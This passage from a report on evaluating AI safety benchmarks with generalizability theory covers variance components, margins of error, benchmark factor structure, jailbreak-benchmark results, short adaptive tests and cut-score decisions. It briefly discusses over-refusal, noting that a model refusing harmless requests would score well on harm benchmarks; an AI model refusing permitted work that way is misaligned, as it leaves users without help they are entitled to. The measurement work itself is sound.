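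If the hazard categories are treated as fixed, σ²(h) and σ²(mh) no longer count as error, but the composite score applies only to the listed categories and their weights. The weights are a judgement about which harms matter most and cannot be estimated from the data.

### Eight benchmarks and three factors

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, provide much better evidence about the correlations between benchmarks. They collected one reply from up to 192 models to each of 5,255 prompts from eight benchmarks. They estimated each model's ability on each benchmark with an item response model like the one described earlier for languages. They then used factor analysis on the 134 models with complete scores to look for a few underlying dimensions that could reproduce the correlations between the eight abilities.

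One factor explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%. The table shows which benchmarks define each of the three factors and how each benchmark scores replies.

| Factor | Benchmarks | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, with OR-Bench-Hard at the opposite end | Language models as judges |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer | A text-similarity model and a classifier |
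| Contextual harm | AdvBench and Health-ORSC | Matching text strings |

Refusal strictness is almost uncorrelated with truthfulness (0.01) but has a correlation of 0.65 with contextual harm. Some benchmarks reward opposite behaviour. Models that refuse more harmful requests on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench tend to answer fewer harmless requests on OR-Bench-Hard, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77.

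Different statistical criteria point to two or three factors, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues regard as robust only the conclusion that there are at least two. They describe the factor names as summaries that still need validation.

In the scoring column, no type of scoring appears under more than one factor. AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer both test whether models refuse harmful requests, yet neither belongs to the refusal factor. Some of the separation between factors may therefore come from the scoring methods. Scoring the same replies from all eight benchmarks with one judge would help test this.

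The correlations are far more precise with 134 models than they would be with five. A measured correlation of zero has a 95% interval of about ±0.17 with 134 independent models and ±0.88 with five. The real intervals are somewhat wider than ±0.17 because many of the models are closely related. Qwen models alone account for 36 of the 192.

Averaging negatively correlated benchmarks into an overall score cancels much of the difference between models. If two standardized scores have a correlation of −0.7, their average keeps only 15% of the variance that each had between models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues show that reversing the sign of OR-Bench-Hard makes it agree with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, and raises the average correlation among the three from −0.18 to 0.78. The reversed composite is a coherent measure of strictness, but it would be a poor measure of safety because models would score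 higher on it by refusing harmless requests.

### How much a single overall score can represent

The three studies use different scales, but it is possible to compare them by asking how reliable a score from one category or benchmark would be as a guide to the average over many. If that coefficient is r, an average of k equally weighted scores has a coefficient of

Eρ² = k·r / [1 + (k − 1)·r]

The table applies this formula to the published figures. For the item response study, r is the average correlation between benchmarks. All four rows treat the categories or benchmarks as random.

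| Scores in the average | Models | Coefficient for one | Coefficient for four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contreras's domains | 20 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Benchmarks in *Safety Under Scaffolding* | 5 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| All eight benchmarks in the item response study | 134 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Its five benchmarks of harmful requests | 134 | 0.57 | 0.84 |

The two studies that include mixed benchmarks found similar results, which makes the low coefficient from five models more believable than its interval alone would suggest. In the last row, benchmarks that all test whether models refuse harmful requests rank models much more consistently than benchmarks that also cover truthfulness and excessive refusal.

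An overall score for refusing harmful requests can therefore be a reasonable way to compare models, if evaluators report the category scores with it. An average that also includes bias, truthfulness and excessive refusal mainly reflects the choice of benchmarks and their weights, so evaluators should report those results separately.

The narrower score can be an incomplete measure of safety even when the benchmarks agree closely. A model that refused every request would do extremely well on all five benchmarks of harmful requests, and its score would be reliable. Only a separate test with harmless requests would show that it refuses those too.

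## How many prompts each category and cell needs

Once a pilot has provided estimates of the variance components, an evaluator can calculate a planned test's margin of error before running it, or calculate how many base requests are needed to reach a required margin. The margin depends much more on how many different requests and styles the test contains than on the number of replies.

### Four ways to spend 240 calls

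With each component divided by the number of levels averaged, the error variance of one model's unsafe rate in one hazard category is

σ²(Δ) = σ²(s)/n(s) + σ²(b)/n(b) + σ²(w)/n(w) + σ²(e)/n(e)

Here n(s), n(b), n(w) and n(e) are the total numbers of styles, base requests, wordings and replies in the category. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of σ²(Δ).

The table applies this to the invented variance components from the earlier example: 0.0300 for base requests, 0.0200 for wordings, 0.0400 for replicates and 0.0004 for style. The unsafe rate in that example is about 10%. Every design in the table uses 240 calls.

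| Design | Styles | Standard error | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 requests, ten replies to each | 1 | 5.1 points | ±10.1 points |
| 80 requests, three wordings of each | 1 | 3.2 | ±6.3 |
| 240 requests, each sent once | 1 | 2.8 | ±5.5 |
| 240 requests, each sent once, 60 per style | 4 | 2.2 | ±4.3 |

In the first design, the ten replies almost eliminate the replicate noise, but 79% of the error variance comes from having only 24 requests with one wording each. The last two designs cost the same to run and differ only in how the requests are phrased.

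A test with one style has a standard error of at least 2.0 points, the square root of 0.0004, so its margin would be at least ±3.9 points even with a million requests.

Spreading the styles over different requests also works better here than sending each request in every style. Sending 60 requests in all four styles takes the same 240 calls but gives a standard error of 2.9 points.

Having too few judges can also limit reliability, however many questions are added. *Ask Which, Not How Good* found that on MT-Bench, under the benchmark's own scoring protocol, reaching a generalizability coefficient of 0.75 took 77 questions with one judge and 30 with two. A single judge could not have reached 0.80 with any number of questions.

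### How many requests a margin requires

If the evaluator sends each request once, the number needed for a given margin is

n = [σ²(b) + σ²(w) + σ²(e)] / [(margin/1.96)² − σ²(s)/n(s)]

When the bottom of the fraction is zero or negative, no number of requests is enough. With the same invented components, the results are:

| Styles | Requests for ±5 points | Requests for ±3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 359 | Impossible |
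| 2 | 200 | 2,626 |
| 4 | 164 | 671 |
| 8 | 150 | 489 |

These numbers are for one category. A test of 12 categories, with four styles and a margin of ±5 points in each, would need 12 × 164, or 1,968 requests.

The style component is the least certain input. If the 0.0004 came from five styles, the earlier plausible range applies, a standard deviation of 1.2 to 5.7 points. At the low end, one style and 178 requests would achieve ±5 points. At the high end, four styles would be too few however many requests were used, and reaching ±5 points would take something like eight styles with about 380 requests. Extra styles are easy to add, so it makes sense to use more than the pilot's best estimate suggests.

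The variance components also change with the unsafe rate, as does the useful margin of error. A margin of ±5 points is of little use when the rate is 2%. At that rate, the variance of one label is 0.0196, and a margin of ±1 point requires about 750 independent requests, even without any style effect.

### When repeated replies are worth the money

The comparison of 240-call designs treats calls as the only cost. New requests also take time to write and check, and a repeated reply takes neither. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) worked out the consequences for coding benchmarks. The most efficient number of replies per request is

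r = √[(cost of a new request / cost of a reply) × σ²(within) / σ²(between)]

where σ²(within) and σ²(between) are again the variances within and between prompts. In its data, the ratio of the two variances was 0.28. One run per problem was best if new problems were free, repetition began to pay when a problem cost more than about 3.5 runs, and five runs were best when it cost about 88.

Suppose, with invented prices, that each new safety request costs $2 to write and check, and each reply costs 2 cents to generate and label. The example components give a within-prompt variance of 0.0400 and a between-prompt variance of 0.0500, so the formula puts the best number of replies per request at about nine. On a budget of $500, the evaluator can afford 247 requests with one reply each or 229 requests with nine. Ignoring style, the standard error is 1.9 points with one reply and 1.5 with nine. Repeats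 are worthwhile here because they displace only 18 requests. An evaluator who already has thousands of suitable requests would do better to send new ones than to repeat the same ones.

The best use of extra calls can also change once a benchmark runs out of questions. In the MMLU analysis in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, a strategy that only added questions stopped reducing error once it had used them all. A strategy that then added new prompt variants reached about half that error at the larger budgets.

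Repeated runs can also help bound the estimation error. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) sets these bounds using disagreements between runs of the same task, so the interval narrows when repeats hardly vary. On LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, its intervals were narrower on average than those from uniform random sampling for 15 of 16 model configurations. The median reduction in width was 30.6%, with both methods using 1,100 outputs per configuration.

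### Testing projections against real results

A projection is useful only if the final test is about as precise as predicted. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, checked the accuracy of such projections on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems with many problems per template. The templates correspond to base requests. A small mathematics model answered the problems, and Qiu repeatedly sampled 100 of them, varying the number of templates they came from.

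| Templates | Problems per template | Standard deviation of the score | 95% intervals that contained the full-pool score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2.7 points | 99% |
| 50 | 2 | 3.9 | 92% |
| 20 | 5 | 6.6 | 69% |
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 51% |

The intervals in the last column treat all 100 problems as independent. Their width is almost the same in every row, while the actual error more than triples.

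Qiu then estimated the components from a pilot of 15 original questions and used them to predict the results for 85 others. The predicted standard deviation with ten templates was 3.49 times that of the most spread-out design, and the measured ratio was 3.52. Both ratios are medians over 20 ways of splitting the questions, and individual predictions were off by up to 16%.

The prediction was this accurate only because it accounted for the limited number of templates. The error is smaller when a test covers much of a finite pool, as with the sample of ten languages out of 40. The term for requests is multiplied by 1 − n/N, where n is the number of requests tested and N is the number in the pool. Leaving out such corrections caused errors of 13% to 21%. An evaluator should apply them only when the score is for the existing benchmark, since the wider set of possible requests has no such limit.

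A pilot can also help correct the interval from a test that used too few sources. Resampling whole templates from the ten-template test gave intervals that contained the pool's score only 85% of the time. Widening the ordinary interval using the pilot's estimate of the correlation between related problems gave intervals that contained the score 93% to 98% of the time in all the concentrated designs.

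Earlier results can replace a pilot. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks from 12 code repositories, Qiu used ten past submissions to predict the precision of tests on 119 others. For tests of 40 tasks from two or more repositories, the predictions were within 3% of the median result. Individual submissions varied more, so a team should recalculate the variance components from its own results. Correlations from mathematics or code benchmarks do not transfer to harmful requests, but the method needs only past results labelled by base request, which safety benchmarks could publish.

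### A high coefficient with a wide margin

A plan that aims for a high reliability coefficient can still leave the unsafe rates very uncertain. In the invented table of three models and four requests, the variance components were 0.0367 for models, 0.0356 for requests and 0.0133 for the residual. With 12 requests, each sent ten times as before, the dependability coefficient is

Φ = 0.0367 / [0.0367 + (0.0356 + 0.0133)/12] = 0.90

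Most psychometricians would consider that good, but each model's rate still has a standard error of 6.4 points, which gives a margin of about ±12.5 points. A model with a measured rate of 30% could have a true rate of 18% or 42%.

The coefficient is high only because these models' scores differ so much. If the variance between models were a tenth as large, Φ would fall to 0.47, the margin would still be ±12.5 points, and reaching a Φ of 0.90 would take 120 requests. An evaluator who needs a margin of ±5 points should choose the number of requests based on that margin rather than on Φ, which here means 76 requests.

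For comparisons between models, *Ask Which, Not How Good* recommends planning with the minimum detectable difference:

MDD = 1.96 × √[2σ²(δ)]

Like the margin of error, the MDD does not depend on the variance between models. In the study's data, the bootstrap interval was about 7% either way for the MDD, but more than 100% for the variance between models.

With 12 requests, the MDD for the three invented models is 9.2 points, so an observed gap of that size is just statistically significant. A true gap of 9.2 points would reach significance only about half the time, because chance makes the observed gap smaller than the true one in half of all tests. Replacing 1.96 with 2.8 gives 13.2 points, the true gap that the evaluator would have an 80% chance of detecting.

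### Estimating single cells

A test with four hazards, four personas and two languages has 32 cells. If a cell contains 24 requests in one style, each sent once, the first set of invented components gives a margin of about ±12.6 points, so the interval around an unsafe rate of 10% would start below zero. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative for proportions, avoids impossible values but is no more informative. For two unsafe replies out of 24, it runs from 2.3% to 25.8%, and that range doesn't account for variation between styles.

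When there are many cells, some will also look alarming by chance. If all 32 cells had a true unsafe rate of 10% and used independent requests, the highest observed rate would average about 24%. An evaluator who reports only the worst cell will usually overstate its unsafe rate.

Using the same requests in several cells gives more precise estimates of the differences between cells. The table gives the margin for the difference between two personas with 24 requests each.

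| What the two cells share | Margin for the difference |
|---|---|
| Only the style | ±17.0 points |
| Style and base requests | ±13.9 |
| Style, base requests and exact wordings | ±11.3 |
| The same, with ten replies to each prompt | ±3.6 |

When both cells contain the same texts, chance variation between replies is the main source of error, so repeating each prompt helps a comparison between cells far more than it helps an estimate of an average rate. The figures assume that changing the persona has the same effect on every request. If the effect differs between requests, that variation would remain in the difference between cells, and ten replies per prompt would not reduce it. Sharing requests also means fewer have to be written, since 32 cells with 164 requests each need only 656 base requests if the eight cells within each hazard use the same ones.

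**Partial pooling** makes the individual cells more precise by moving each measured rate towards the average of similar cells. The pooled estimate is

average + w × (cell's rate − average)

with w = σ²(cells) / [σ²(cells) + σ²(error)]. The weight w is small when the cells differ little or when each cell has few requests.

Suppose the cells' true rates have a standard deviation of four points around an average of 10% (another invented figure). With 24 requests per cell, σ²(error), excluding the style that all the cells share, is 0.00375, and w is 0.0016/(0.0016 + 0.00375), or 0.30. A cell with six unsafe replies out of 24 has a measured rate of 25% and a pooled estimate of 14.5%. The typical margin falls from ±12.0 points to ±6.6. A mixed model fitted to all the cells makes this adjustment automatically and can also allow for requests that appear in several cells.

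However, pooling attributes part of a truly exceptional cell's high rate to chance. A cell with a true rate of 30% would have an average pooled estimate of only 16%, and such a cell matters most in a safety evaluation. Evaluators can use pooled estimates to choose which cells to examine, then test those cells with new requests and report the new results separately.

### When no reply is unsafe

The 3/n rule given earlier for a test with no unsafe replies approximates an exact limit. With a true unsafe rate of p, the chance that n independent requests all get safe replies is (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

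p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a cell of 24 requests produces no unsafe responses, the upper limit on the unsafe rate is 11.7%, so the result doesn't show that the rate is below 10%.

| Upper limit to establish | Independent requests needed, all with safe replies |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Repeated replies to the same prompts can't fill these quotas. Ten replies to each of 24 prompts make 240 replies, and the formula would give a limit of 1.2% if they were independent. If the outcome depended entirely on the prompt, the limit would be 11.7%. With the example components, two replies to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.56, so the formula for clustered prompts gives 240/(1 + 9 × 0.56), or about 40 independent replies, and a limit of roughly 7%. The correlation has to come from a pilot or earlier results, because it can't be estimated from a test with no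 unsafe replies.

All these limits hold only for the styles in the test, and only if the judge catches every unsafe reply. If the judge misses 16% of unsafe replies, the limit for 24 requests rises from 11.7% to about 14%.

### Twenty-four requests per hazard

Many published tests have about this many prompts per category. The table uses prompt counts from *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) and *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026). The margins are best cases for one model with a 10% unsafe rate. They assume that prompts are independent, each prompt gets one reply, and style has no effect.

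| Benchmark | Categories | Average prompts per category | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 314 | 18 | ±13.9 points |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 5 | 20 | ±13.1 |
| MLCommons Jailbreak v1.0 | 11 | 24 | ±12.0 |
| AILuminate, one language | 12 | 2,000 | ±1.3 |

A few prompts per category are enough if the evaluator needs only an overall score. Under the same assumptions, the 264 requests in Jailbreak v1.0 would give that score a margin of about ±3.6 points.

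MLCommons Jailbreak v1.0 measures how well safeguards work when users try to bypass them. Eight open-weight models each receive 264 base requests, first as written and then in one or more altered forms. The unsafe rate was 11.1% for the original requests and 18.7% for the altered ones.

The original requests produced 192 replies per hazard, 24 from each model. The 1.6% rate for violent crimes is three unsafe replies, and the 3.7% rate for indiscriminate weapons is seven. Testing eight models does not make up for the small number of requests. With the example components, the margin for a hazard's average rate would be ±4.2 points if the models failed on unrelated requests and ±9.4 points if they all tended to fail on the same ones.

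The requests are also not a random sample. Maple and colleagues tried about 12,000 public AILuminate prompts on 12 models. They kept those that drew an unsafe reply from at least two models, ranked them by the number of safe replies, and retained the top 75 in each hazard. Two reviewers then chose 24 that were clear, short and easy to alter. If a hazard had at least 75 prompts with exactly two unsafe replies, all its candidates would have had an unsafe rate of about 17% in this screening. The selection suits a study of how much the alterations change a model's replies, but it makes the original rates a poor guide to how often models fail on AILuminate prompts in general. A margin of error doesn't correct for this selection.

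Maple and colleagues call the benchmark a design study in the sense of generalizability theory. They mean a first run that measures how much variance each element contributes, so that they can decide how large the next run should be. The usual term for this is a G-study, or pilot. The published results include rates and judge errors but no variance components, so other evaluators cannot yet use them for projections.

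The judge was a larger problem than the number of requests. Against human labels, it passed 16.4% of unsafe replies as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe replies as unsafe. Those error rates can't hold for the whole benchmark. A judge that flags 37.9% of safe replies and 83.6% of unsafe ones would flag at least 37.9% of any mixture, but this one flagged only 18.7% of the replies to altered requests. This is probably because the human-labelled set was different. It had 859 replies from 15 other base requests and 12 models, and one person labelled most of them. These error rates can't be used to correct the benchmark's results, because the correction formula for judge errors would give a negative unsafe rate.

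MLCommons withheld each model's results by hazard because it concluded that a margin of error would reflect only the sampling of requests, not the judge's mistakes, and that 24 requests per hazard was a small sample. For version 1.1, it plans to add more human labels, use a new judge, and draw requests from AILuminate's private test set. If the example components applied, a margin of ±5 points for one model in one hazard would require about seven times as many requests, spread over four styles.

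### Short tests of selected items

Two studies suggest that far fewer prompts may be enough. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten selected prompts could reproduce the ranking of models on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench or OR-Bench-Hard, with a correlation of 0.92 to 0.94. That would cut the cost of running each benchmark by 97% to 99%.

The method relies on an item response model fitted to many earlier models' replies. It measures how much a prompt reveals about a model as

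information = a² × P × (1 − P)

Here P is the model's probability of a safe reply, and a is the prompt's sharpness factor, written α in the earlier equation for languages. For a prompt with a = 2, the information is 1.00 when P is 50% and 0.19 when P is 95%. An adaptive test therefore uses prompts whose outcomes are hard to predict. After each reply, it updates its estimate of the model's ability and selects the next prompt to match that estimate.

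Spagliardi and colleagues tested the same approach on six benchmarks. They repeatedly set aside ten models, fitted the item response model to the others, and compared the ranking from a short test with the ranking from the whole benchmark. The table shows how many adaptively chosen prompts it took to reach a rank correlation of 0.90, and how well the same number of random prompts did.

| Benchmark | Total prompts | Adaptive prompts needed | Correlation with as many random prompts |
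|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.73 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.75 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.78 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | More than 3,000 | 0.97 |

The savings vary widely. Random prompts did as well as selected ones on HarmBench and better on SafetyBench, where about 556 random prompts reached 0.90. In Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' data, once 50 prompts had been used, random selection recovered the full score at least as accurately as adaptive selection on five of eight benchmarks.

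A correct ranking is much easier to obtain than an accurate unsafe rate. On Anthropic Red Team, 67 of the 77 models gave safe replies more than 95% of the time. A developer cannot tell from a model's rank among them whether its unsafe rate is 0.1% or 4%. Six prompts from AIR-Bench 2024 cover at most six of its 314 categories, so a developer can estimate rates for the others only by assuming that safety in the tested categories predicts safety in the rest.

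An adaptive test seeks out prompts with uncertain outcomes, so a very safe model and a much less safe one may both fail about half of theirs. The share of unsafe replies therefore doesn't estimate the unsafe rate either. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues convert the results into a predicted benchmark score with a regression fitted to earlier models. For the three benchmarks on which ten selected prompts worked well, the prediction error was 18% to 34% lower than with ten random prompts. If error falls with the square root of the number of prompts, the selected ten predict about as accurately as 15 to 23 random ones, which is still fewer than the 24 per hazard in Jailbreak v1.0.

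The conversion also assumes that the prompts that were hard for earlier models will be hard for a new one. Spagliardi and colleagues warn that the difficulty estimates depend on which models were tested. Both studies drop prompts on which the models differ little or not at all, since these don't help rank them. The dropped prompts include requests that every earlier model refused, so a short test would miss a new model that complies with them.

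Short tests work well for frequent checks during development, when a team wants to know whether a model has changed since the previous version. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend them for this, but note that reproducing a benchmark's score with a short test does not show that the benchmark predicts safety in use. To estimate the unsafe rate in a category, an evaluator still needs a random or representative sample of that category's requests, with the sample size based on the variance components.

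## Reporting the score and deciding with it

A margin of error or reliability coefficient is useful only to readers who know which sources of error it includes. In Brennan's writing test, the same variance components give a generalizability coefficient of 0.74 if the same raters mark every topic, 0.76 if each topic has its own raters, and 0.88 if the topics are fixed. Brennan warns that quoting a test's reliability without explaining how it was obtained can be very misleading.

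### What a report should state

| Item | What to include |
|---|---|
| Object of measurement | The model version, the hazard category and the definition of an unsafe reply |
| Facets | The levels of each facet in the test, and whether the facet is random or fixed |
| Variance components | Estimates for a single reply with their intervals, any negative estimates, and the models and date of the pilot |
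| Final design | The numbers of requests, styles, wordings, replies and judges, which facets are crossed, and how the evaluator treated missing replies |
| Error | The absolute and relative standard errors, and the formula for any coefficient |
| Judge | False alarms and misses against human labels |
| Selection | How many versions of the model or the test the developer tried before choosing this result |
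| Coverage | Hazards and kinds of use that the test leaves out |

A statement for one category can be short. All the figures in this example are invented, and the variance components are the ones used in the examples of test size.

> Model A gave unsafe replies to 24 of 240 fraud requests in English, or 10.0% (95% margin of error ±4.3 points). Each base request was sent once, with 60 requests in each of four styles. Requests, wordings, styles and replies are random facets. Language, judge and temperature are fixed, and no request had a persona. A pilot in May 2026 with five models, 100 requests and five styles gave these variance components for one reply: requests 0.030 (95% interval 0.021 to 0.043), wordings 0.020 (0.014 to 0.029), replicates 0.040 (0.036 to 0.045) and styles 0.0004 (0.0001 to 0.0033). The standard error is 2.2 points for the level of the score and 1.7 points for comparisons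 on the same prompts. If the styles component were at its upper limit, the standard error for the level would be 3.5 points. The judge flagged 2 of 200 safe replies and missed 3 of 50 unsafe ones, and the score is not corrected for these errors. The developer tested one version of the model. The test does not cover multi-turn conversations.

### What developers and benchmarks report now

Few published evaluations come close to this. Yu and colleagues found that 94% of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed acknowledge uncertainty, but usually through a disclaimer. AIR-Bench 2024, for example, gives refusal rates without confidence intervals.

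Where intervals exist, they often cover only one source of error. According to Solomon Messing's *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, two benchmarks of AI agents, MLE-bench and PaperBench, base their standard errors on repeated runs of the same tasks. In its GPT-5 system card, the safety and performance document released with the model in August 2025, OpenAI resamples the attempts at each problem and acknowledges that this "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals". None of the benchmarks in Messing's survey gives a full set of variance components.

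Reports outside safety show that publishing variance components is practical. *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language teaching with 1,000 tasks and three runs of each, reports that differences between tasks make up 85% to 92% of the variance. It combines variation from replies and judges into one other component. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), an audit of the brands that models recommend, also reports bootstrap intervals for its components and generalizability coefficient. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) obtains intervals for its coefficients from a Bayesian model.

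### How more data can make an interval worse

A confidence interval that accounts only for item sampling can become less trustworthy as the sample grows. In Messing's analysis of 4,676 Chatbot Arena comparisons, ordinary 95% intervals from one judge and one instruction contained the full panel's average only 78% of the time at 2,000 comparisons. Intervals that also included variance from judges and instructions contained it at least 95% of the time at every sample size.

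Extra comparisons narrow the ordinary interval but don't move its centre closer to the panel's average. Suppose a model's unsafe rate is 10% according to a full panel and 12% according to the one judge in use.

| Independent replies | Margin of error | Intervals that contain 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±6.4 points | 91% |
| 1,000 | ±2.0 | 51% |
| 10,000 | ±0.6 | Fewer than 0.1% |

The correct interval cannot become narrower than a minimum width set by the numbers of judges and instructions. In Messing's safety and political-ideology data, the ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the full ones.

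### Publishing the best of many results

A developer can exploit the same error by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best score. If K versions are equally good and their errors are independent, the best score exceeds the true value on average by

E[max(Z₁, …, Z_K)] × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the error, and each Z is a draw from a standard normal distribution. For 27 versions, the first factor is about 2.0. Messing chose 27 because earlier research found that Meta had tested that many private variants of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena before launch and published only the top scorer.

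The table gives Messing's estimates of the average gain in Elo points, the arena's rating scale. The first column of figures uses the 4,676 comparisons, with a median of 163 per model. The second projects the gain to 3,464 votes per model, the median at launch on the live site.

| Source of the ratings | Gain with the smaller sample | Gain with 3,464 votes per model |
|---|---|---|
| Human votes | 45 | 10 |
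| One judge, one instruction | 56 | 41 |
| Three judges, five instructions | 32 | 7 |

When people do the rating, collecting more votes removes most of the gain, because much of the error comes from sampling votes. Most of the gain remains with one judge and one instruction.

Developers have an incentive to publish the lowest unsafe rate from their safety tests. In the model statement above, the relative standard error is 1.7 points. If a developer tested 27 versions on the same prompts and all had a true rate of 10%, the lowest score would average about 6.6%. Retesting the chosen version on new requests, with a new sample of styles, would remove this advantage.

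### Comparing two models

The error that matters depends on the decision. *AI Cartography* (2026) makes this point about rankings based on an average over six benchmarks, where any interaction between model and benchmark counts as error. For comparing two models given the same prompts and scored by the same judge, the relative error is the relevant one.

With a relative standard error of 1.7 points, a gap of 4.7 points between two models is statistically significant. If the two scores came from separate tests with different requests and styles, the absolute errors would apply and the gap would have to be 6.0 points. Requiring that the models' published margins don't overlap is stricter still, because margins of ±4.3 points overlap until the gap reaches about 8.5 points. A reader who relies on overlap will therefore miss many real differences.

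### Passing a fixed limit

When a policy sets a maximum unsafe rate, the evaluator needs the absolute error and the distance between the score and the limit. Suppose the limit is 15% and the standard error is 2.2 points. The evaluator can be 95% confident that the true rate is below the limit if the measured rate is 11.4% or less, and above the limit if it is 18.6% or more. Between those values the result is inconclusive, so the policy needs a rule for that case.

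Robert Brennan and Michael Kane devised a dependability index for tests with a fixed limit, or cut score, λ. Brennan (2003), in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*, derives it from the agreement between two tests built in the same way. For one model with scores X₁ and X₂, agreement is the product

(X₁ − λ)(X₂ − λ)

This is positive when both scores fall on the same side of the limit and negative when they fall on opposite sides. Averaged over models and pairs of tests, it equals σ²(τ) + (μ − λ)², where σ²(τ) is the variance of the models' universe scores and μ is their mean. The maximum is the agreement of a test with itself, which also includes the absolute error variance. The index is the ratio of the two:

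Φ(λ) = [σ²(τ) + (μ − λ)²] / [σ²(τ) + (μ − λ)² + σ²(Δ)]

Subtracting the agreement expected by chance, (μ − λ)², from the numerator and denominator of Φ(λ) gives the ordinary dependability coefficient Φ. When estimating Φ(λ), the evaluator must correct for error in the observed mean, which otherwise makes the estimated squared distance between the mean and the limit λ too large on average.

Suppose models' unsafe rates average 10% with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the standard error is again 2.2 points.

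| Limit | Φ(λ) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.65 |
| 15% | 0.88 |
| 20% | 0.96 |

The test is the same in every row. Decisions become more dependable as the limit moves away from most of the models.

Φ(λ) describes a group of models, so it can be misleading about any one of them. Even when Φ(λ) is 0.88, a model with a true rate of 14% has about a 32% chance of scoring above a limit of 15%, and two such tests would give it the same pass-fail result only 56% of the time. *Pass-Fail Reliability for Tests With Cut Scores* (Breyer and Lewis, 1994) describes a way to estimate the chance that two versions of a test give the same result, by dividing a single test into halves. Most readers will find that probability easier to interpret than Φ(λ).

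Another option is Kane's error-tolerance ratio, which divides the typical error by the amount of error that is acceptable for the decision. Brennan applies it to blood pressure readings with a limit of 120. The error was 29% of the typical distance between a person's true value and the limit for two laboratory readings, and 133% for a single reading at home. A safety evaluator can also set the tolerance directly. If errors of up to 5 points are acceptable, a standard error of 2.2 points gives a ratio of 0.44.

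### Error differs between models and score levels

A single standard error pooled across models can be wrong for each of them. With 240 independent requests and no style effect, the standard error is 0.9 points at an unsafe rate of 2%, 1.9 points at 10% and 3.2 points at 50%. Pooling three models with those rates gives 2.2 points, which is more than twice the correct figure for the safest model and about a third too low for the least safe.

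Psychometricians call the error for one person or score level the conditional standard error. *Raw-Score Conditional Standard Errors of Measurement in Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 1998) gives methods for both absolute and relative error. In the simplest case, the evaluator takes the variance of one model's results across requests, divides it by the number of requests, and takes the square root. If styles are random, the evaluator also has to add their contribution.

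The US standards for educational testing, which Gui quotes, call for conditional errors at several score levels unless there is evidence that the error is constant. They also call for an investigation when errors are likely to differ substantially between subgroups. Lee, Harris and colleagues (2026) show how to report conditional errors for educational tests alongside reliability coefficients and the consistency of classifications.

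The difference can change a decision. To show that a rate is below 15%, an evaluator should use the standard error for a model whose true rate is 15%. If every variance component grows in proportion to the variance of a single label, the standard error rises from 2.2 to 2.6 points, and the highest passing score falls from 11.4% to 10.7%. A model that scored 11% would then fail instead of passing.

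### Averages and worst cases

A common objection to this approach is that safety depends on the worst failures, while variance components describe an average. If a model gives usable instructions for a weapon once in 10,000 requests, that reply barely affects its unsafe rate but may do more harm than all its other failures combined. The unsafe rate also usually weights all failures equally. Of the 210 benchmarks Yu and colleagues reviewed, only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those justify the levels on principled grounds. People who want harmful help can also keep rewording a request, which is why Zhou and colleagues count a request as unsafe if any of its forms draws an unsafe reply.

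A variance analysis can still help, because models with the same average can behave very differently under repeated attempts. Models C and D from earlier both have an unsafe rate of 10%, but C always fails on the same prompts and D fails at random. After 20 attempts at each prompt, C would still have failed on 10% of the prompts, but D would have failed at least once on about 88%. Testers can therefore compare the variance between prompts with the variance within them to decide whether to search for prompts that the model fails on or to repeat each prompt many times.

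Worst-case figures have measurement error too. The share of requests with at least one failure can only rise as an evaluator adds attempts, so two models' figures are comparable only if the evaluator tried equally hard with both.

These replies don't fully address rare or unobserved failures. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 requests has about a 21% chance of appearing in a test of 240 independent requests. If it doesn't appear, it contributes nothing to the estimated variance components. A model fitted to common failures also can't predict a kind of failure that nobody has observed. To find such failures, people or software have to deliberately try to cause them.

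For rare, severe failures, the main figure to report is the share of base requests that produce at least one severe reply within a stated number of attempts. The evaluator should describe the methods and effort behind those attempts, define severe replies separately, and have people check them. If a random sample of requests produces no severe replies, the evaluator should report the upper limit on their rate. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 independent requests with no severe reply.

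The expected number of severe failures in use is also informative. At a rate of 0.01%, a million relevant requests would produce about 100 severe failures. Calculating this number requires an estimate of how often users make such requests. Yu and colleagues found that systems with similar benchmark scores can differ tenfold in implied risk once such estimates are included. They also suggest treating the measured failure rate as a lower bound and adding a safety margin for conditions that the test did not cover.

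### Omitted hazards and old estimates

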